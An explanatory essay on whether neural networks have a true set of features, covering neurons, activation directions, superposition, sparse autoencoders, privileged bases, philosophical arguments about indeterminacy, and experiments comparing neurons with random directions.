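# Does a neural network have a true set of features, and what do manipulable explanations show about it?

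## What are neurons, directions and features?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The people who build a network choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the network ends up following, and mostly they do not know what those rules are. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work them out after training. Much of this research consists of pairing a part of the network with something in the input. For example, researchers might say that one unit stands for dog snouts, or that a combination of units stands for plural subjects. Such a pairing may be a discovery about the network or only one of many useful descriptions,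 and it is hard to tell which.

### One layer as a point in space

A neural network computes in stages called layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A *neuron* is one hidden unit of a layer, and its output for a given input is a single number, its activation. The network computes the activation by multiplying the incoming numbers by the neuron's weights, adding up the results and applying an activation function to the sum. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have such units in their feed-forward blocks, also called MLP layers. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses the word "neuron" for exactly these units, and counts a neuron as active, or "firing", when its output is positive.

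The outputs of a layer's neurons form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Two neurons give a point on a plane, and the 512 neurons of a small research model give a point in a space with 512 axes. Nobody can picture that space, but the same arithmetic applies. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on image classifiers, uses the term *activation space* for all the possible combinations of neuron activations.

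Suppose a layer has just two neurons, A and B, and for some sentence A outputs 3 and B outputs 1. The layer's state is then the point (3, 1). Neuron A's output is how far this point lies along the A axis, but we can also measure along any other line through the origin. Along the diagonal that weights A and B equally, which is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one, the measurement is 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 1, or about 2.8. Along the opposite diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), it is about 1.4. A *direction* in activation space is a weighted combination of this sort, and a single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

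The two diagonal readings hold the same information as the two neuron outputs, since you can compute either pair from the other. So the fact that a layer has neurons is not enough reason to describe it neuron by neuron. But the architecture can provide a reason, as when ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neuron axes computationally different from the diagonals. Researchers call axes a *privileged basis* when the architecture or the training treats them differently from other directions. This gives some reason to expect features to line up with those axes, though they may not.

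### Features and feature bases

A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, such as "is in French", "contains a curve" or "has a plural subject". It is hard to define more precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which set much of the present vocabulary, considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature. This includes far too many, such as "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of the features "cat" and "car". The second requires a feature to be something people understand, but then a network that picks up a chemical regularity unknown to chemists has no feature for it, which seems wrong. Elhage and colleagues settle loosely on the third, which defines features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they acknowledge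 that this is slightly circular. Much of the later dispute is about whether there is any basis for the intuition that "cat" is a feature and "cat plus car" is not.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers call features: single neurons, linear directions, the entries that a sparse autoencoder learns, and the components of circuits (subnetworks that carry out some computation). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word for structure inside the network, and requires that its activation both predict a concept and affect the behaviour that goes with it. Distinguishing a property from the structure that represents it avoids some confusion. For example, "is in French" is a feature, while the line along which a layer's state moves when the text is French is a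 direction.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features have directions. Elhage and colleagues suppose that a layer's state is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁ is the strength of feature 1, W₁ is its direction, and so on for the other features. Barez and colleagues review evidence on both sides, including representations that no single line captures, and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

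A *feature basis* is a set of directions that someone proposes as the units in which a layer represents its features. Interpretability papers use the word "basis" more loosely than linear algebra does. In linear algebra, every point of the space must be a combination of the basis directions in exactly one way, so a basis for a plane has exactly two directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "overcomplete linear basis" for one with more directions than the layer has neurons. The list of directions that a method like this paper's learns is also called a *dictionary*, which is a less misleading name.

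If we add the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) to the axes of A and B, the point (3, 1) has more than one description: 3 of A plus 1 of B, or 2 of A plus 1.4 of the diagonal. Both are exact, so we need another criterion to choose between them.

### Crowded neurons and what to do about them

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues describe another, in a small language model, that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The term doesn't specify why a neuron responds this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives rotation as a very simple cause. If a layer stores "French" along one diagonal of the two-neuron plane and "cooking" along the other, neurons A and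 B both respond to French text and to cooking text. The layer loses no information, because the diagonals are at right angles and measuring along them recovers each property perfectly.

Training can also favour a mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the network predicts that word with certainty and assigns equal probability to three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the network always assigns equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

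*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a single number stores two features. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. A later stage that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both occur, because they cancel and neither is detected. If each feature occurs independently in 5 per cent of inputs, both occur in one input in 400. A purely linear readout does much worse, because it never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

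Rare features can therefore share dimensions with little error, provided that the readout is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small trained networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were common, a network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, a network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Large language models may well do something similar, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

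If a layer does hold more features than neurons, one has to find their directions without knowing them in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train for this purpose. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Write x for the activations on one input. The SAE approximates x by

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary, scaled to length one; fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that direction is active on this input; b is a constant offset; and Σᵢ means the sum over the whole dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes the strengths as fᵢ(x) = ReLU(M(x − b) + c)ᵢ, with a matrix M and a second offset c, so no strength is ever negative. Training adjusts M, b, c and all the directions to make the following quantity as small as possible, on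 average over many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the SAE's version of them. The part after it is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths of all the active directions multiplied by λ, a positive number the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active directions and a worse reconstruction. The length of dᵢ is fixed because otherwise training could lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

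The penalty selects among descriptions that are equally exact. If an SAE's dictionary contains the axes of A and B and the diagonal, it will describe the point (3, 1) as 2 of A plus 1.4 of the diagonal, because that total, 3.4, is smaller than the total of 4 for 3 of A plus 1 of B. This doesn't show whether the network uses the diagonal, because the objective doesn't take into account what later layers do with the activations. Researchers also make some of the choices, such as the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 directions, and focused on one with 4,096.

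### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest way to find out what a unit (a neuron or a learned direction) stands for is to run a large collection of texts or images through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and look at the *top-activating inputs*. If they are all legal clauses, people infer that the unit detects legal clauses. But these inputs cover only the upper end of the unit's activation range. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how well neurons can be told apart by the texts that activate them. They compared neurons with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates a layer's computation. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from across the whole range.

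A *feature visualization* is an image computed to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats. People interpret the result as a picture of what the unit detects. Unlike a collection of photographs that strongly activate the unit, the method can separate what causes the activation from what often appears alongside the cause. Without constraints, it mostly produces high-frequency noise, so practitioners add constraints that favour natural-looking images. When these constraints are strong, it becomes unclear how much of the picture comes from the network.

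A single image may also show too little of what activates a unit. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated a deliberately varied set of images for the same unit, all of them showed fur, but some had no eyes. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon similar to the fur in colour and texture.

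An *attribution map* scores each pixel or token (a word or piece of a word) in a single input by how much it mattered to a single output. The saliency map, a simple version, uses a derivative to measure how much the score for "dog", for example, would change if a pixel changed slightly. When the scores are laid over the photograph, people infer that the network based its decision on the bright region. Barez and colleagues write more cautiously that such maps can indicate which parts of the input influence a prediction, but do not reveal how the network represents those parts, and that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction.

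*Written neuron descriptions* state in a sentence what a neuron responds to. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) was the largest early effort, covering all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. A stronger model, GPT-4, read text excerpts with each neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. A model then used only the description and a text to guess the neuron's activation at each token, and the description was scored by how well the guesses tracked the real values. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

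Even those descriptions were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the 0.6 per cent of neurons whose descriptions GPT-4 had scored highest, treating each description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. When a description implied that the neuron would fire, it did so 64 per cent of the time (a precision of 0.64), and the descriptions anticipated half of the actual firings (a recall of 0.50). Experiments that intervened on the neurons found no evidence that they played a causal part in how the model handles the concepts described. A more accurate description of when a neuron fires would not necessarily show what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron active on full stops, which might prepare a capital letter for the next word or might advance a count of sentences.

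### Two questions

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They stayed agnostic, though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as some evidence for the first view. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, regard the absence of ground-truth units as a limit on the whole field, and built a special language model to check methods against. There is also more than one candidate set of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the features SAEs find are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that plain neurons can be as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

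Each of the four kinds of explanation is something computed (a list, an image, a map or a sentence). To use one as evidence of a network's true set of features, we have to infer from it what the network represents. That inference needs a separate argument, because researchers have managed to set some explanations almost at will while barely changing the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

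## What would make one set of features the true one?

Whether an image or a sentence is good evidence of a network's true set of features depends on what "true" means. Researchers apply at least four standards, often without separating them. *Describability* requires each unit in the set to have one meaning that a person can put into words. *Use* requires the rest of the network to depend on the unit. *Uniqueness* requires that no other set does equally well. *Recurrence* requires the same set to appear when someone trains the network again, at another size or on other data.

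### Four standards and a stairway lamp

Picture a stairway lamp with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. The lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. Two tiny networks predict the lamp from the inputs x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for "up" and 0 for "down":

Network P: A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = A − 2B

Network Q: A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), B = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = A + B

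P and Q both give the right answer for all four settings of the two switches. In P, neuron A counts the switches that are up, and B fires only when both are. In Q, A fires when only the first switch is up, and B fires when only the second is. Every neuron has a short description and affects the output, so both sets of neurons meet the standards of describability and use. But if some training runs end in P and others in Q, neither set recurs across all runs.

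Uniqueness is harder to judge, even within P. The output depends only on A − 2B, which is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise, so someone could say that P represents a single feature, "exactly one switch is up", along one direction that mixes the two neurons. That direction better describes what the output uses from the layer, while the neurons better describe how the layer computes, because ReLU acts on each of them separately. Whether another set of features is as good as the neurons therefore depends on what the set is for. Researchers call a set *identifiable* when the evidence and assumptions fix it uniquely, apart from harmless relabelling such as reordering the neurons. Some theorems guarantee identifiability under particular assumptions.

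A set of features can also recur without being useful to the network. Photographs vary a lot in brightness, so a method that looks for the directions along which activations vary most might find a brightness direction in every training run, even if no later layer depends on it. A neuron can also be useful without fitting any single description. For example, a neuron that adds a signal for French to a signal for tax law may be indispensable if a later layer uses another neuron to subtract the French part. Elhage and colleagues settled on defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. This is mainly a standard of recurrence, so a feature could meet it even if the network made no use of it.

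### When does a unit represent something?

Philosophers have given most thought to whether the network uses the features. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, bases tests for language models on conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. The tests divide a network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns the input into activations, and a downstream part, which turns the activations into an output. They are also relative to a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. The activations represent a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, if they meet three conditions.

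The *information* condition is that the activations carry information about the property. To check this, a researcher trains a probe, a classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and tries it on inputs that were not in its training data. The quantity of interest is the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the property, h is the activation, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). A probe with a low error therefore guarantees that the mutual information is high.

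The *use* condition is that the network uses this information to perform the task. The test is to remove the information, leave everything else in the activation as it was, and see whether the output gets worse. It is hard to confirm that the information is gone, because nobody knows how the downstream part of the network extracts it. Harding therefore requires the removal to work against every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the downstream part. If that part is linear, for example, only linear probes count. Which probes qualify in general is an open problem. It is also hard to remove the information without changing anything else. Suppose a model has to choose between "wave" and "waves" in a sentence about a man with some children. If erasing the information about number also scrambles the information about which noun is the subject, a wrong verb does not show that the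 model was using number.

The *misrepresentation* condition requires that activations can represent an input incorrectly. Harding imagines that the language model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and that a researcher attributes this to the model representing "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could test this explanation by shifting the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, without changing anything else, and checking whether the model's judgment of the sentence improves.

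Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine an exact copy of an English language model with one additional neuron, which outputs a negative number when the subject of the sentence is masculine and a positive number when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves like the original on every input. It meets the information condition perfectly, since a probe needs only its sign. It fails the use condition, because setting it to zero cannot change any output. It also fails the misrepresentation test, because if it gave the masculine value for "the woman", correcting the value would not improve any output. So it does not represent gender in Harding's sense, even though the description "positive for feminine subjects" would predict its activations without error. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several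 disciplines, supports the same conclusion for brains, because information that one area holds but cannot pass on plays no role in the organism's behaviour or in any explanation of it.

A careless intervention can give the opposite result. In Sutter and colleagues' example, with invented numbers, suppose the additional neuron outputs −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine. Suppose also that a perpendicular direction, which determines the verb, has the value −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. "The man next to the counter" is then the point (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" is (2, −1). If we treat the diagonal between the two axes as one feature and overwrite the first sentence's value along it with the second's, the point moves by 2 along each axis, to (0, 1), and the model continues with "are". The model then appears to compute the verb's number from the subject's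 gender, although it never does. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and found such features in pretrained language models on two tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition.

Harding requires an intervention to leave other information unchanged. This intervention would fail that requirement because it turns a singular subject into a plural one. But the requirement covers only the properties the researcher thought to check.

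Harding calls the three conditions building blocks of a theory of representation, but does not claim they are necessary and sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information condition but drops misrepresentation, on the grounds that representing or misrepresenting something does not explain anything by itself. It also objects to making representation relative to a task. A bigger gap for the question of a true set is that the conditions apply to one component at a time. In network P, "both switches are up" and "exactly one switch is up" each have a direction that carries the information and affects the output, so we can't tell from passing the tests which of the two belongs in the true set.

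### The case for indeterminacy

Perhaps nothing could tell us. Three arguments from twentieth-century philosophy point that way, although none of them was originally about neural networks.

In 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". Quine assumed that the linguist's evidence consists of which sentences speakers accept or reject in which circumstances. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a momentary stage in the life of a rabbit, so speakers would accept "gavagai" in the same circumstances whichever of these the word applies to. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" would help only after the linguist has translated "the same", and a linguist who prefers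 "rabbit part" can translate this phrase as "part of the same animal as". Quine also assumed that nothing beyond this kind of evidence makes a translation correct, and concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. He argued that even whole sentences can have translations that fit everything speakers are disposed to say but are not equivalent to one another.

Neural networks allow the same trick of compensating adjustments, and here it is plain algebra. If h is the list of activations, W the weights of the next layer and R any invertible change of axes, then

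W h = (W R⁻¹)(R h)

If a unit in the next layer has weights 2 and 1, its weighted sum for the earlier point (3, 1) is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The same point has the values 2.83 and 1.41 when measured along the two diagonals. If we also rewrite the weights as 2.12 and 0.71, the sum is still 7. This changes our description of the units and of what the next layer does with them, but every output stays the same.

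In his permutation argument (1981), Hilary Putnam drops the restriction to what speakers accept and supposes that we know which sentences are true. An interpretation of a language pairs each name with a thing and each predicate with a collection of things. We can shuffle all the things in the world by some rule, so that each name refers to whatever the rule substitutes for its old bearer and each predicate applies to the substitutes for its old members. If Felix was among the cats, then Felix's substitute is among the cats' substitutes, so every true sentence stays true. In Putnam's example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, and "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world. Putnam rejected the objection that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word, on the grounds that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

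Putnam's argument seems to matter less for networks than Quine's does. David Lewis replied to Putnam that a causal constraint on reference has to hold in fact, and that it doesn't matter whether a sentence stating the constraint can be reinterpreted. An experiment can establish that photographs of cats activate a certain neuron and photographs of cherries don't. Someone might still worry that "activate" could mean something else, but that worry applies equally to language about anything.

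Nelson Goodman's argument (1955) is about prediction. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims disagree about emeralds first examined later. Whether a colour's definition has to mention the date depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" is "grue" with the colours reversed. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would look as artificial to them as "grue" does to us.

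"Cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are in this position. If s is the sum and d the difference, then "cat" is (s + d)/2, a mixture of the two supposedly artificial features. So being able to define "cat plus car" in terms of "cat" is no evidence that "cat" is the real feature. Goodman favoured predicates with a long record of use in past predictions. That may be sensible for people, but it makes the choice depend on human habits, and someone looking for the network's own features wants it to depend on the network.

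Goodman's puzzle also applies to any single description of a neuron, because other descriptions fit all the inputs tested so far but differ on untested ones. Unlike Goodman's emerald collector, researchers can make up a new input and run the network on it today, although they will never test every possible input.

### What looking inside adds

Quine deliberately left the speaker's brain out of the evidence because he was interested in publicly shared usage. Interpretability researchers have no reason to leave out a network's internals. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that only the amount of computation our tools require limits what we can observe and change inside an artificial network. With this access, we can rule out many rival descriptions. In the example with the diagonals, the network applies ReLU to A and to B,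 and we can see from the weights that a description on which it applies ReLU to the two diagonals instead is false.

Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows a limit of this reply. A circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 when the first two inputs match, B₂ is 1 when the last two match, and the output C is 1 when B₁ and B₂ match. A second description of the circuit replaces B₁ and B₂ with D₁, which is the same as B₁, and D₂, which is 1 when B₁ and B₂ match. This description loses no information, because D₁ and D₂ together determine B₂. But D₂ is always equal to the output, so in this description C copies D₂ and D₁ has no effect on anything.

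Suppose we want to test whether the circuit uses the fact that its first two inputs match. Let the inputs be 1, 1, 0, 1, so that B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the output is 0. If we switch B₁ to 0 and hold B₂ fixed, the output becomes 1. If we switch D₁ to 0 and hold D₂ fixed, the output stays 0. Both results are correct, because the two experiments hold different things fixed. We had hoped to use this test to choose between the two sets of variables, but its result depends on which set we start with.

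One could open a physical circuit and see whether it has a separate gate for B₂. Neurons are a bit like gates, but many hypotheses about features concern directions or curved structures that correspond to no single part. To test these hypotheses, researchers need a mapping from the network's states to the hypothesis's variables, and they have to decide which mappings to allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed that one can map any network to any algorithm if the mappings are unrestricted. Allowing only rotations is much stricter, but it assumes something about how networks store information, and the parasite features show that even linear mappings can mislead. Researchers can therefore rule out a great many feature sets by looking inside a network, but more than one may remain, and the same is true of rival circuits.

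### One concept or two?

The standard of describability has its own problem, because the number of meanings a neuron has depends on the concepts used to count them. The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars has two meanings if the concepts are "cat face" and "car front", but only one if the concept is "two round shiny things side by side above a horizontal line".

In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity alone can't determine which things belong under one concept. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, have endlessly many properties in common, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms, being possible to drop, and not hearing well. To say how similar two things are, we first have to decide which properties matter. Murphy and Medin proposed that people decide this using background theories, meaning their knowledge of how things in a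 domain work and relate to each other. Children, pets and photo albums look like a random assortment until we learn that the category is things to rescue from a burning house.

A neuron might be active on texts about vinegar, lemon juice and the fluid in car batteries. A cook might well say that it responds to two unrelated things, but a chemist would say that the same neuron responds to one, because all three are acids. So the number of polysemantic neurons in a network depends partly on the concepts that the researchers, or the models that write the neurons' descriptions, use to interpret them.

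We can't make every neuron monosemantic just by naming it cleverly. The label "acid" leads us to expect that the neuron will respond to rhubarb, which nobody has tried, while "vinegar or lemons or battery fluid" gives us no reason to expect anything new. A good unifying concept should also make sense of what later layers do with the neuron. Still, one philosophical objection to Murphy and Medin is that they conflate several questions, including what makes a concept useful and what makes it refer to the things it does. Similarly, "acid" can be a handy summary for chemists even if the network itself doesn't group these texts as acids. To show that it does, we would need evidence about how the network uses the neuron.

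### Realism, pluralism and instrumentalism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) includes among the field's open problems how to divide a network into parts and what its features are. There are roughly three positions on what a solution would look like.

A realist thinks that a network has its own features, which a feature basis can get right or wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a similar view in its definition of the field as the search for explanations that are ontic (about what is really there in the model), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. The best argument for realism is that it would explain why some sets of features work so well. If a set recurs across networks and correctly predicts the effects of new interventions, it would be odd if it corresponded to nothing real. But recurrence can also come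 from the data or the method, as with brightness, and the realist still has to say what makes B₁ and B₂ more real than D₁ and D₂.

A pluralist accepts different sets of features for different purposes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) cites a precedent from physics when it asks whether interpretability can expect unique answers. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For the lamp network P, a pluralist would use the two neurons to explain how the layer computes and the mixed direction to explain what the output depends on, and would see no conflict between them. Pluralism is harder to defend when two sets imply different results for the same experiment, because at least one of them must then be wrong about something, whatever its purpose.

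An instrumentalist declines to answer this question. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* connects this attitude to constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory should get the observable facts right but need not be a true account of what lies behind them. On this view, we can use the features from a sparse autoencoder to predict and control a model without claiming that they are its real concepts. This avoids much of the metaphysics, but it requires us to be honest about what the tools deliver. The instrumentalist also has less reason to trust a feature outside the conditions where it was tested. A realist can explain why the feature should keep working, though this confidence is unfounded if the realist is mistaken.

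*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends a view about whether beliefs exist that falls between realism and instrumentalism. It begins with pictures made of 900 black and white dots, which show five black bars under varying amounts of random noise. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are fairly clear, sending the rule for drawing them plus a list of the exceptions takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. When there is so much noise that the rule and its exceptions are no shorter than the dot-by-dot list, the bars are no longer a real pattern.

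The test also rules out cheating by giving every possible picture its own name and sending only the name, because there are so many possible pictures that each name would need 900 bits too. Similarly, a dictionary of features with a separate direction for every text in the training data describes each activation with a single entry, but the dictionary is about as long as the data.

More than one pattern can support successful predictions about the same data. Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in some data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts more errors than Brown, who uses a complicated one. Both get rich. They may disagree about particular cases, each winning some of those bets and losing others, with nothing in the record that would help either of them improve. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact makes one of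 them the correct one. On his view, a pattern still has to make betting on it profitable, and the patterns astrologers see in events have not made anyone rich that way.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies this view to language models. It holds that a network can have real linguistic structure without a hard-coded circuit for it, and that interpretability is unlikely to show clearly which algorithms are the real ones.

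Dennett's test would rule out arbitrary feature bases, but several others might well pass. Applying it also means deciding which data the features should compress. Sutter and colleagues' additional neuron is a real pattern in the activations, since a very short rule about the gender of the subject gives its value on every input. But that rule about the neuron doesn't make the model's outputs any easier to predict.

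## Do individual neurons carry more meaning than other directions?

Neurons are the obvious candidate for a network's own feature basis because people build networks from them. They would be a much weaker candidate if a random direction in the same layer were just as easy to describe. For some layers, there is a mathematical argument that neurons should be no easier to describe than random directions. Researchers have compared neurons with random directions since 2013, and their results disagree, partly because they measured meaning in different ways.

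### The rotation argument

In a layer of two neurons, a photograph of a cat might produce the activations (1, 0) and a photograph of a car (0, 1). Neuron A then responds to cats and neuron B to cars. Rotating all the activations anticlockwise by 45 degrees sends any point (a, b) to (0.71a − 0.71b, 0.71a + 0.71b). The cat moves to (0.71, 0.71) and the car to (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron A is now positive for cats and negative for cars, and neuron B has the same output for both.

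Suppose a unit in the next layer detects cats by giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. If we turn these weights by the same angle, they become 0.71 and 0.71. The unit's sum for the cat is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and its sum for the car is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, as before.

As with Quine's compensating adjustments, replacing the next layer's weights W with WR⁻¹ cancels the rotation R. If the layer is linear, this gives us a second network and not just a new description of the first. A linear layer computes its activations as Vx, where x is its input and V its weights, with no activation function, so we can build the rotation into the layer by replacing V with RV. The new network's output is

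(W R⁻¹)(R V) x = W V x

which is the first network's output for every possible input. A neuron in one network is a diagonal in the other. Someone who studied the first would report a cat neuron and a car neuron, and someone who studied the second would report neither, although no test of behaviour could tell the networks apart. So nothing about the function that a linear layer helps to compute makes any axis special.

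ReLU breaks this symmetry. In the original network, it leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged because neither contains a negative number. In the rotated network, it turns the car's (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), which raises the cat detector's sum for the car from 0 to 0.5. Undoing the rotation in the next weights no longer restores the original function. The only linear changes before ReLU that the next layer can always undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number. Both keep the same set of axes, so ReLU, unlike a linear layer, distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions.

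This is the main example of a privileged basis. Anthropic researchers used the idea in 2021 to distinguish two kinds of space inside a transformer. The hidden units of an MLP layer have a privileged basis because of their activation function. The *residual stream* should not have one. It is a running list of numbers for each token, which every attention and MLP block reads from and adds its output to. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that blocks do this through matrices that can take any values. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust all those matrices to match, and get the same function with completely different coordinates.

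Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried to explain more precisely why features might line up with neurons. With two neurons, ReLU moves every point that is positive on A and negative on B onto the A axis, so only neuron A's activation can distinguish those inputs. They predicted that neurons that fire while others are silent would be the easiest to interpret. In an image classifier, neurons that tended to fire along with the rest of their layer scored lower on the paper's measure of interpretability, as predicted. But the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts also has a ReLU, so ReLU doesn't always align features with neurons.

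### Random directions in image classifiers

The earliest comparison found no advantage for neurons over random directions. Interpreting units by their top-activating images assumes that units are the right things to look at. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They picked the top images for single units and for random directions, using images the network had not trained on.

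They started with a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s with a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another were mostly 2s with a straight diagonal stroke. The top images for random directions looked just as closely related. For one direction they were 2s with a loop at the lower left, and for another they were 3s and 2s with a round stroke at the upper right. The researchers then repeated the comparison with photographs and AlexNet, an image classifier, and the top images again seemed related for both single units and random directions. They concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units," holds the semantic information in a network's high layers.

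The evidence for this was visual inspection. The paper shows four rows of digits for units and four for random directions, but it doesn't score how consistent each row is or include rows of randomly chosen images for comparison. Two of the eight descriptions also contain an "or", as in "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and with enough alternatives a description can fit almost any row of digits.

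The same paper introduced adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after a change people can hardly see. AlexNet classified a varied set of photographs as ostriches after such changes. Szegedy and colleagues connected this to their first result by noting that a unit's top images show how a layer behaves on a subset of inputs but do not explain how it behaves on the rest. This limitation also applies to their own rows of images.

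Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgment by eye with a score. They assembled a large set of images in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of image locations, and marked the region of every image where the unit was above that level. They then compared these regions with the regions that people had labelled as, for example, "lamp". The score, called intersection over union, is

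IoU = (area that lies in both regions) / (area that lies in at least one of them)

with both areas added up over the whole dataset. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8 per cent of their area. To score a layer, they counted how many different concepts had at least one detector.

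They applied this to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. When they rotated the activations at random, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. They also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further as the rotation increased. If any direction were as good as any other, rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

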